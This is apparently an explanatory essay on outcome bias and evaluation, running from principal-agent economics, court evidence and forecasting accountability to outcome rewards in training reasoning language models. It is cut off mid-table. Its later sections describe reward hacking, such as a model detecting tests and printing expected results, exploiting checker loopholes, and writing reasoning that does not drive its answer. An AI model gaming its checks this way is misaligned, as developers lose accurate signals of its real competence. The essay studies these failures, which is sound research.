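The principle has exceptions. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, note that it is known as one of the few general results in this field, and that researchers have used it to test whether companies pay their chief executives efficiently. But Holmstrom's proof uses a method that covers only small changes in the agent's action. Chaigneau and colleagues describe a manager who could work on a project within his firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. His hours in the office are evidence of whether he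 is shirking. But if he is tempted by the far-fetched project instead, paying him for those hours won't help, because he can pursue it from his desk.

Another exception arises when the principal can't take money away from the agent. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that evidence about effort may then have no value in a contract. If a manager already gets nothing after a poor result, further evidence that he was lazy can't reduce his pay.

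### When courts reason correctly and still distort behaviour

Holmstrom's principal chooses the whole pay scheme in advance, whereas a court estimates what a defendant did and compares it with a legal standard. In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (2023), the legal scholar Omer Pelled argues that a court can do this rationally and still give people the wrong incentives. Pelled accepts for the sake of argument that courts draw the correct inference from an accident, but concludes that they should disregard the accident as evidence in most cases.

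Pelled builds on Calfee and Craswell's work on how people behave when they can't be sure how a court will judge them. Court errors reduce the difference between the penalties that careful and careless people can expect, which gives people less reason to be careful. But taking extra care also reduces the risk of being punished by mistake, which gives people more reason to be careful. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of errors courts make, and errors that mostly go against defendants push people towards too much caution.

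A driving example shows how correct reasoning can produce such errors. Suppose the speed limit is 50 mph, and a court using only skid marks and witnesses would, on average, correctly estimate the speed of a driver doing 50. Fast drivers have more accidents, so the court is right to treat the accident as further evidence of speed, and it raises its estimate by 3 mph. A driver who was doing 50 when a dog ran into the road will therefore appear to have been doing 53. A driver who gets home safely is probably slower than average, but no court lowers its estimate of his speed, because his case never comes to trial. Anyone who wants to appear to have kept to the limit after an accident therefore has to drive at about 47 mph.

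Pelled makes an exception for outcomes that can count either for or against the defendant. The missing gun in *Sherrod v. Berry* seems to qualify, because a gun in Sherrod's coat would have supported the officer's account. Pelled also allows accidents as evidence where the law otherwise gives people too little reason to comply, since the extra caution is then welcome. If courts can't exclude the evidence, he thinks lawmakers should adjust the legal standard. In the driving example, they could set the limit slightly higher than they otherwise would.

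This argument is compatible with Wittlin's view that accidents are relevant evidence, because she is mainly concerned with the accuracy of verdicts, while the argument is about how people behave before anyone sues them. A judge who wants the most accurate verdict may therefore have to admit evidence that a judge who wants the best incentives would exclude. There is some reason to put accuracy first in the case at hand, because the injured person has an interest in a correct verdict whatever its effect on other drivers.

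### What experts do when they expect hindsight

If evaluators overestimate what an expert could have known, the expert has a reason to change how he works. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, calls this error *information projection* and models it with a simple formula. Suppose the true probability that someone had a piece of information was p. An evaluator who also has it believes the probability was (1 − ρ) × p + ρ, where ρ runs from 0 for no bias to 1 for complete bias. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.5, she thinks the probability was 55%.

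Madarász uses the example of a dinner party to show that this makes evaluators underrate people on average. Alex cooks either fish or meat for Tanya. He is equally likely to be kind and try to cook her favourite, or selfish and cook his own. All he has to go on about her taste is a hint that is right two thirds of the time.

| | Right dish | Wrong dish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Alex is kind, correctly judged | 57% | 40% | 50% |
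| The same, if Tanya assumes he knew her taste | 67% | 0% | 39% |

Tanya gives Alex a little too much credit for the right dish and far too much blame for the wrong one. Her verdicts fail the consistency test because they average 39%, when they should average the 50% she began with.

A radiologist may have to read an unclear X-ray that will be much easier to read once later scans have shown where the tumour is. An evaluator who judges him as if he had known this will underrate him on average. He will still give the best diagnosis he can, because a success always looks better than a failure. But he can reduce the damage to his reputation by choosing which information to collect.

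The radiologist's choice of tests depends on how each test relates to what the evaluator will learn later. Madarász calls two pieces of information *substitutes* if having one makes the other less useful, as with a house's street address and its full postcode. They are *complements* if having one makes the other more useful, as with latitude and longitude. The radiologist will order too many tests that substitute for the later information, such as an extra MRI scan that shows much the same thing. The evaluator will then know little that the radiologist didn't know at the time.

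A doctor who expects to be judged in hindsight will also order too few tests whose results become easier to read once the outcome is known. An unclear mammogram may be the best way to catch a cancer early, but an evaluator who knows where the tumour was can see it on the old image and wonder how he missed it. A social worker has a similar reason not to telephone a foster family when the call is likely to be inconclusive, because the call will look like a clear warning if the child is later injured. The fear of hindsight can discourage people from creating the records that would let an evaluator judge their decisions without relying on the result.

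Madarász cites a study in which a large majority of physicians said they ordered some tests and avoided others to protect themselves. Other research found that weaker liability rules reduced medical costs without reducing the quality of care. These findings fit his model, but they don't show that information projection is the cause. Physicians might behave the same way simply because being sued is expensive and unpleasant, even when they win.

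More scrutiny normally helps a principal control an agent, but in Madarász's model it makes the radiologist more defensive. Holmstrom suggested investigating only failures, which saves money if the investigators are unbiased. But if they exaggerate what the radiologist could have seen, this policy gives him more reason to order unnecessary scans. Madarász finds that, under certain conditions, it helps to examine successes more closely than failures.

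### Paying people to choose the worse option

Outcome bias can also reward a decision maker for doing something the evaluator doesn't want. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Floods are rare, so in most years the dike looks like a waste of money. Voters who judge by what happened will usually prefer a politician who didn't build it, even if they would have wanted the dike when considering the risk beforehand.

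Loewenfeld tested this idea at a laboratory in Toulouse. Agents chose between two lotteries, and the winnings went to a principal. One pair of lotteries paid the following amounts, with each column equally likely:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | €19.98 | €10.76 | €1.54 |
| Worse lottery | €1.09 | €19.53 | €10.31 |

The worse lottery offers the same three prizes as the better one, each reduced by 45 cents, so anyone who wants more money should choose the better one. But the worse lottery pays more in two cases out of three. The principal saw which lottery the agent had chosen and then decided whether to give a €10 bonus to him or to another agent picked at random. Principals could not keep the money, so they had no financial reason to deny the agent the bonus.

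The 73 principals who knew the results gave the bonus 61% of the time to agents who chose the better lottery and 67% of the time to those who chose the worse one. The difference is small but statistically significant. Another 68 principals, who had to decide without knowing the results, gave the bonus for 86% of the better choices and 34% of the worse ones over the four pairs of lotteries in the experiment.

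It takes very little outcome bias to produce this reversal. Suppose a principal puts a weight w on how much more the chosen lottery paid than the other one would have, and a weight of 1 − w on how much better it was on average. In the second and third cases, the worse lottery pays €8.77 more, while the better lottery is worth only €0.45 more on average. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she will reward the worse choice in both of those cases whenever:

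w × 8.77 > (1 − w) × 0.45

This holds for any w above about 5%, and Loewenfeld estimated w at 59% for a typical principal. In another pair, the better lottery's prizes were higher by €5.23 instead of €0.45, and principals rewarded the better choice more often than the worse one.

Principals didn't seem to want the worse lottery for themselves. When they made their own choices at the end of the experiment, they took the better lottery in 94% of cases. Of the 73 principals who had seen results, 22 had been more likely to reward agents for choosing the worse lottery in the table but chose the better one for themselves.

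Most agents expected this pattern of bonuses, but most still chose the better lottery, including most of those who believed the worse one was more likely to earn them a bonus. Loewenfeld thinks many didn't connect their beliefs about the bonuses with their own choice. Economics students and people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the lottery with the better chance of a bonus. This suggests that outcome bias does most harm when sophisticated agents work for less sophisticated principals, which may well describe fund managers and their clients better than students in a laboratory.

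In Holmstrom's terms, these principals did not need the result, because they could see the action itself. The evaluators in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game made the same mistake of using the result, but there it only weakened the reward for effort. Loewenfeld's lotteries were designed so that this mistake would reverse the reward.

In a larger online experiment in 2025, Loewenfeld planned to show principals a summary of their bonus decisions and the incentives these created, then let them revise some of the decisions. Loewenfeld (2025) explains in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* that principals who had made a mistake should correct it, while those who meant to reward good results should leave their decisions alone. Some agents would also work repeatedly for the same principal, who could then see how her bonuses affected their choices. The trial registry entry, *Outcome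 Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (Loewenfeld, 2025), lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

### Agents who can shape every measure

In Holmstrom's model, the agent chooses only how hard to work, and the result depends on that effort and on luck. Many managers can also decide which costs to report this year, which customers to survey and what to put in the file for the auditors.

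*Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) considers an extreme case, in which the agent can choose how probable every combination of measurements is, including measurements that the contract can't use. The informativeness principle then changes, so that a measure is valuable if it gives the principal more information about the outcome she cares about, whether or not it gives her any about the agent's action. If the contract can reward that outcome directly, other measures add nothing.

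Holmstrom assumes the manager can improve his chance of passing the audit only by being careful, which also helps the project. If the manager can also influence the audit separately, he will spend time preparing for it, and an owner who pays him for passing will get good audits without better projects. She should then use the audit only if it helps her estimate something she values and can't yet measure, such as profits ten years away.

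Under the best contract, according to Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, the principal estimates each thing she values, adds up the estimates using her own weights, and pays the agent according to the total. Suppose a hospital's owners care equally about its finances and its patients' health, but can measure the finances far more precisely. Under the older approach, they might base pay mostly on the finances, because precise figures reveal more about effort. Under the revised approach, they should give their best estimate of patients' health equal weight, even though it is rough.

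The revised principle fits the fact that companies usually tie executives' pay to only a few measures. Holmstrom's model predicts elaborate contracts that cover many different events, but he also recognises that simple contracts cost less to run, which could explain the short lists too. The agent's control over a measure is a better guide to whether it belongs in the contract. A repairman can't choose which part of a machine will fail, so the cause of a breakdown is useful to include in his contract. A chief executive has a lot of influence over the company's accounts and the records of how he made a decision. If he can shape those records as freely as everything else, owners who can pay him for profit shouldn't also pay him for a well-documented decision.

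## What goes wrong when evaluators judge the choice instead of the result?

The usual remedy for outcome bias is to judge the decision rather than its outcome. This worked in Loewenfeld's lottery experiment, where principals who didn't know the results mostly rewarded the better choice. But those principals could see every prize and its probability. An investor can find out which shares her fund manager bought, but usually not what he knew when he bought them. If he expects her to check his purchases, he has a reason to buy shares that make him seem clever.

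Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, works out when this does harm. In his model, an expert receives a private signal about which of two options will succeed. Able experts get more accurate signals, but nobody, including the expert, knows whether he is able. After he chooses, his employer revises her opinion of his ability. He cares only about that opinion, because it determines whether she keeps him. She can't tie his pay to results by contract, so Holmstrom's finding that more information about an agent never hurts the principal doesn't apply.

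### The fund manager's choice

Prat (2004), in an earlier version of the paper, presents his main example as a choice between two portfolios, one of large established companies ("blue chips") and one of small technology firms. Each is equally likely to do better in a given year, and half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises a good year for technology, but in a good year for blue chips his signal is no better than a coin toss. A less able manager's signal is a coin toss every year. Among 80 managers, the signals will on average fall like this:

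| Signal | Better portfolio | Able managers | Less able managers | Chance that the manager is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Technology | 20 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Technology | Blue chips | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Blue chips | Technology | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Blue chips | Blue chips | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |

Suppose first that the investor learns only whether the manager picked the better portfolio. If all 80 follow their signals, 50 of them succeed, which is 5/8. Of those 50, 30 are able, so after a success she should think it 3/5 likely that her manager is able. Of the 30 who fail, 10 are able, so after a failure the figure is 1/3. Prat gives 2/5 here, but that is an arithmetic slip, since her opinions have to average to the 1/2 she started with:

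5/8 × 3/5 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/2

The slip doesn't affect the argument. The manager wants to succeed because success looks better than failure, and following his signal gives him the best chance.

Now suppose that the investor also sees which portfolio he bought, and that she still expects managers to follow their signals. She will then judge him by the last column of the table. A manager with a blue-chip signal knows that technology has only a 1/3 chance of doing better. He can work out what she will think of him on average after each purchase:

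Blue chips: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

Technology: 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

So he buys technology shares, although he thinks they will probably do worse. If he is wrong, she will think as well of him as if he had correctly bought blue chips.

Every manager with a blue-chip signal reasons this way, so all the managers buy technology and are right only half the time. The investor also can't tell which managers are able, because they all make the same purchase. If investors treated a technology purchase as a bad sign, the managers could all buy blue chips instead, but the investor would be no better off. Prat proves that in this example, no stable pattern of behaviour lets the investor infer anything about the signals from the purchases.

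Prat calls this conformism because the manager does what investors expect an able person to do. It isn't the same as caution, since here it means buying the more exciting shares.

### When is it safe to look?

The example is extreme because ability is useless in a good year for blue chips. Prat gives the exact condition under which managers will still follow their signals when investors can see their purchases. When both kinds of year are equally likely and technology is the choice that suggests ability, it is:

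A(blue chips) / A(technology) ≥ P(technology signal | good year for blue chips) / P(technology signal | good year for technology)

Here A is how much more often an able manager recognises that kind of year than a less able one. In the example, the left side is 0/0.5, or zero, and the right side is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, so the condition fails. If able managers could recognise 75% of good years for blue chips, both sides would equal 1/2 and the condition would just hold. The investor could then look at the purchases without affecting what managers buy, and the purchases would help her tell able managers from the rest.

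When the condition fails, she should promise not to look, but she will be tempted to break the promise. Suppose managers trust her and follow their signals. If her manager then fails, she could learn a great deal about his ability from his portfolio. A manager who held blue chips in a good year for technology is certainly less able, while one who held technology in a good year for blue chips has an even chance of being able. Prat shows that she gains most from looking afterwards in the cases where she most needs to have promised not to. The promise also works only if she can't work out the portfolio from its return. That would be easy with two portfolios and published share prices, but much harder with a real fund that holds hundreds of shares.

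The trouble arises because the investor sees what the manager buys but not his signal. If she could see the signal too, he couldn't hide it by buying something else and would have no reason to ignore it. In practice, she usually has to rely on his own explanation of why he bought the shares, which he can adjust as easily as the purchase.

### Seeing the choice before the result

An evaluator who sees a choice long before its result is in an even worse position because, as Prat writes, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." Suppose able managers recognise 90% of good years for blue chips, so that the condition above easily holds. If investors see both the purchase and the result, a manager whose signal favours blue chips can expect them to put the chance that he is able at 47% if he buys blue chips and 30% if he buys technology. If they see only the purchase, those chances are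 47% and 52%, so he will buy technology.

Prat therefore concludes that the more likely an evaluator is to see results, the more freely she can look at choices. He gives health system reform as an example of the opposite case, because its main provisions are public at once but its effects take years to appear. He points out that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gave citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government had carried it out. This rule fits his model, although governments have other reasons to keep their discussions private.

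Prat also cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, which suggested that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. The result was surprising because professionals monitor pension funds and question the managers about their strategy, while most people who buy mutual funds look only at yearly returns. Prat's model could explain the result, but the two kinds of fund differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence for the model.

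### Agreeing with the boss

Sometimes the result is never known, and the evaluator can compare the expert's judgement only with her own. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers then have an incentive to agree with their supervisors. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss needs to know some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can estimate it, and his estimate improves the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can reward hard work only by paying him more when his estimate is close to hers.

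A manager can judge an employee's recommendation by comparing it with her own view, as long as he doesn't know what that view is. Suppose his research points to a setting of 100, but he has heard that she favours 60. He might report 70. She then takes his answer as independent support for her view, when it mostly reflects her own opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Developers who train AI systems on human ratings face a similar problem.

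Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should keep her opinion secret for as long as possible, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. The post suggests this is because their own bosses would think less of them if their subordinates disagreed with them. This is plausible, but the post offers no evidence.

Experts may also disagree to impress. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a person who knows how accurate his own information is, while others don't. He may defy an instruction to make them think he has good reason to trust himself. Prat's expert can't do this because he doesn't know his own ability. Prat reports that if the expert knows something about his ability, the pressure to conform is weaker but the main results still hold.

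### When seeing the result does harm

In Prat's model, seeing results always helps the employer, but the model treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that the conclusion depends on this assumption. An expert who cares about his career and knows that others will check his answer may choose whichever option is most likely to be right, even when a mistake in that direction would be far worse.

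Suppose an inspector's test leaves a 20% chance that a batch of food is contaminated. Destroying a safe batch costs £1 million, and releasing a contaminated one costs £10 million. Releasing the batch has an expected cost of £2 million (0.2 × £10 million), while destroying it has an expected cost of £0.8 million (0.8 × £1 million), so he should destroy it. But if his employer later tests every batch and judges his skill by how often he was right, he will look better on average by releasing it, because the batch is safe four times in five. If she never learned which batches were safe, he would have less reason to release it.

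Fox and Van Weelden also find that if one state of the world is much more likely than the other from the start, the employer should never observe both the choice and its consequences. If she gains from learning the consequences, she does even better if she doesn't see the choice. So Prat's advice that results make it safer to look at choices doesn't always hold.

### Do people distort their choices to look able?

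Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested a related model with 282 people in Rotterdam. Half of them formed committees of two, which had to accept or reject a project that was equally likely to gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member got a private hint about the project. Two thirds of the hints were certain to be right and the rest were random. The other participants saw the committee's decision, but not how the project would have turned out, and estimated the chance that each member's hint was not random.

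If the two hints conflict, at least one of them was random. They also cancel out, and the project would then lose 5 points on average, so the committee should reject it. But acceptance makes a better impression, because it suggests that both members received a favourable hint. If committees accept only when both hints are favourable, an evaluator should put the chance of a good hint at 77% after an acceptance and 61% after a rejection. Some committee members earned an extra point for each percentage point in the evaluators' estimates, so accepting a project despite conflicting hints would gain them 16 points for reputation and lose them an average of 5 on the project. Evaluators should anticipate this and give less credit for acceptance. The theory predicts that these committees will then accept a third of the projects on which their hints conflict.

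Evaluators did think better of committees that accepted projects, but committees whose pay depended on the evaluators' opinion accepted doubtful projects no more often than those whose pay didn't. In some sessions, members could also tell the evaluators how confident they were. About half of the members who wanted to look able let their statements depend on the hints they had received, and evaluators who saw statements learned considerably more about ability than those who saw only decisions. People were therefore more honest than in the model, where members who want to look able all say whatever sounds best and evaluators ignore them. A fund manager with a career at stake may be less honest than these students, who were playing for about €20.

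Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, got results closer to the theory. Their experiment varied how much of a committee's work outsiders could see. Transparency made it harder for members who wanted to look competent to pool what they knew, both in discussion and in voting. Renes and Visser add that it made members in that experiment less willing to change their minds. Committee members may therefore reason less carefully if they expect an evaluator to judge their reasoning from the minutes.

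### Forecasters judged on method or accuracy

Many psychologists have favoured asking people to justify how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) over asking them to answer for its result (*outcome accountability*). In earlier experiments, people who had to answer for results thought less carefully and were more reluctant to abandon failing projects. But most of those experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which chance played little part and following good practice usually led to a good result.

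Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Chang and colleagues gave the main groups the same training, then assigned them at random to one of three systems:

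- The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone.
- The process group received scores for method alone. Half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated the written explanations without seeing the forecasts.
- The hybrid group received scores that gave equal weight to accuracy and method.

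The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for each possible answer, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores 0.125:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A single score is a poor guide to skill. If an event really has a 75% chance, a forecaster who says 100% will, three times in four, beat one who says 75%. But over many such questions, the first will average 0.5 and the second 0.375, and lower scores are better.

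When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. For individual forecasters the overall difference was small, and on a second measure of accuracy it wasn't statistically significant. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but Chang and colleagues had not assigned people to it at random.

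In all three groups, people who said they followed the training guidelines made better forecasts, yet the group with the strongest incentive to follow them did worst. Good forecasters may be more likely to follow the guidelines without owing all their accuracy to them. If so, rewarding people for following the guidelines improves accuracy less than the correlation suggests. The process group's explanations were more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But when readers changed a forecast, its accuracy improved by about the same amount on average whichever group had written the explanation.

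The experiment can't show that the incentive alone caused the difference. All the forecasters learned how the questions had turned out, but the outcome group got accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group got theirs only at the end of the season. The outcome group may therefore have had better information to learn from. A different way of scoring method might also have worked better, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

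*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### Choosing what to observe

The forecasting tournament could judge people by results because each person answered many questions, and the clear answers came within months. A board that appoints one chief executive in ten years can't average out luck. It has to consider how he makes decisions, and should ask whether one option would make him look able regardless of the facts. If buying a competitor seems bold and leaving it alone seems timid, a chief executive who knows the board is watching may buy it against his own judgement. If good judgement shows as clearly in the deals he turns down as in those he makes,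 the board can safely look at both.

It also matters whether the evaluator is looking for incompetence or dishonesty. Prat's fund manager may be incompetent but is never dishonest, and Prat acknowledges that investors who can't see a fund's trades are easier to cheat. The investors could have an auditor check the trades for dishonesty without telling them what the fund holds. The manager would then have little to gain from buying shares just to look clever.

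## Does rewarding correct answers teach an AI system to reason well?

Chang and colleagues could score their forecasters on accuracy or on method, and developers of AI systems have a similar choice. A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers a maths problem. Developers can reward the model for a right answer (an *outcome reward*) or for good steps in its reasoning (a *process reward*). A simple program can compare an answer with the answer key, but checking the steps takes an expert or a second AI model.

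A few years ago, process rewards, which score each step of a model's reasoning, looked more promising than rewards for correct final answers. Uesato and colleagues discussed both approaches in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark every step of a model's solutions, then used the marks to train a second model to recognise good solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8% compared with training on final answers alone.

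Since then developers have relied much more on outcome rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which now underlies most openly available reasoning models. In this approach, a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning.

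### Scoring each attempt against its group

DeepSeek's method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that 70% of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability 0.8 and unsound ones with probability 0.5, the same figures as for the chief executive's dismissals. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Before dividing by the standard deviation, which doesn't affect the signs, the two kinds of attempt score on average:

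Sound: 0.8 − 0.71 = +0.09

Unsound: 0.5 − 0.71 = −0.21

Out of a hundred attempts, training encourages 15 unsound ones that happened to succeed and discourages 14 sound ones that failed. Poker players make the same mistakes when they judge a decision by its outcome, which they call "resulting". These mistakes do limited harm in training because it averages over a huge number of attempts. The developer also never has to decide whether any particular attempt was sound.

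Bayes' rule uses the ratio of 0.8 to 0.5 and GRPO uses the difference between them, but in both cases a right answer favours sound reasoning only if the first number is larger.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to problems the model nearly always or almost never gets right. If eight of sixteen attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1, but if only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.9. So a lone success on a very hard problem gets the strongest encouragement, even if the model guessed.

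### A theorem and its main assumption

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem. They write p for the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α for the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, β for the same chance after incorrect reasoning, and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards. They make two assumptions:

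- Correct reasoning succeeds more often, so α > β.
- The group is large enough for its average to be stable, and its rewards are not all the same.

The average advantages are then:

Correct reasoning: (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

Incorrect reasoning: −p × (α − β) / σ

The first is positive and the second negative, so training should raise p. In the example, the numerators are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21.

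The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the first assumption. Wen and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that a model trained on an enormous amount of text has already learned a good deal of logic. They admit that it can fail when a model regularly uses faulty reasoning that happens to produce right answers.

The same algebra applies to any feature that is more common in responses with right answers. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" with "long" in it to explain why DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer responses during training. Long responses were right more often, so training favoured length, perhaps even when the extra text contributed nothing.

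To test the theorem, Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after this kind of training on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Researchers often count a problem as solved if any of up to 1,024 attempts gives the right answer. This measure is lenient because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. By this measure, the original model caught up with the trained one. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 competition, which took place after the original model's training data was collected.

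One of the untrained model's solutions shows why they added the requirement. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The true numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model's final answer was marked correct. Errors that cancel so exactly suggest that the model had seen the answer before.

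The evidence has limits. A fairly small AI model judged the reasoning in each attempt three times, and people checked its verdicts only on some of the hardest problems. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set that included a lot of physics.

The method also has a limit. In the training records, nearly every answer to the easier problems was right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. When every attempt in a group is right, all of them get the same reward, so the method doesn't penalize flawed reasoning relative to sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training goes on, but it can apparently stay high on easy problems.

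### Lucky guesses and loopholes

The advantages in the running example change as follows if unsound attempts succeed more often:

| Success rate of unsound attempts | Average reward | Sound attempts | Unsound attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.845 | −0.045 | +0.105 |

The second row could describe a set of yes-or-no questions where the answer is "yes" four times in five. A model that always says "yes" does as well as one that reasons carefully but sometimes makes mistakes, so training favours neither. In the third row, unsound attempts exploit a fault in the checker, so training makes sound reasoning rarer. For example, a program might detect the tests it has to pass and print the expected results.

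Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same three cases for a checker that makes random mistakes. They define J as the rate at which the checker accepts right solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. They predict that accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative. They confirmed the pattern by adding errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs.

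Their model also implies that random errors only slow learning, as long as J is positive. In practice, training ends at some point, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 in these experiments with an accurate checker. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

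Averages can also hide an unsound method that succeeds more often than sound reasoning. Suppose that 10 of the 30 unsound attempts in the example use a loophole that works 90% of the time, while the other 20 are muddled and succeed 30% of the time. Unsound attempts still succeed half the time overall, so Wen and colleagues' assumption holds. But the loophole has an advantage of +0.19, compared with +0.09 for sound reasoning, so training will favour it most.

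*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested loopholes of this kind on arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with an accurate checker got 85.6% of the answers right, but only 0.6% when the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". A loophole that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned less reward than solving the problem. In another test, the checker accepted numbers close to the right answer. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer let through fewer wrong answers at first than accepting those on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

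A model doesn't always learn to exploit loopholes in its tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that had passed a faulty set of tests but failed a more thorough one. About 48% of them were actually wrong (36% to 61%, allowing for error). Yet the model didn't learn to write more such programs, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on new tasks was unaffected.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

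Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's chain of thought only if the answer depends on it. If the model has in effect settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, a correct answer is as likely after bad reasoning as after good reasoning. α then equals β, and the reward does not favor good reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how much a model's reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning off at different points and making the model answer at once. If the answer hardly changes, the missing text can't have mattered much. They used outcome rewards to train a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after training, and on 18 it ended up mattering very little. On 17, it also became harder for a second AI model to work out the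 answer from the reasoning alone.

On tasks where the reasoning mattered little, a model trained to answer immediately improved about as much as one trained to reason first. The reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This fits the idea that outcome rewards improve reasoning when a task can't be done without it. The models were small, and a larger one might need written reasoning even less for puzzles like these. Yu and colleagues also found that showing the model a few good examples of reasoning first, or adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer, made the reasoning more important without lowering accuracy.

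### Learning about steps from totals

An outcome reward also gives less information than a process reward, because a single number covers every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) works out how much more data a learner needs. In its model, each step has a true reward and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner who sees only the sums can estimate the reward for each step, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on enough old receipts.

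The learner then uses these estimates to predict how well some new strategy would do. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of examples, and |R| is the number of possible reward rules the learner considers. δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C is large if the new strategy often takes steps that are rare in the examples, because the rewards for those steps are hard to estimate.

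If the number of steps doubles, the learner needs eight times as many examples for the same guarantee. That is a large increase, but smaller than the exponential growth researchers had feared. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in current algorithms rather than a basic lack of information in outcomes.

Jia and colleagues' result depends on the outcome being the sum of the step rewards, so that a bad step always lowers the total. When only the final answer is checked, a bad step can go unpenalized. The octagon solution got full marks despite three wrong counts, and marking a million more solutions the same way wouldn't reveal the errors. Their result answers an objection about how much data outcome rewards require, but not the objection that the reward may be for the wrong thing.

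### Better scores from random rewards

A model's test scores can rise even if the reward has nothing to do with correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its score on 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
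|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
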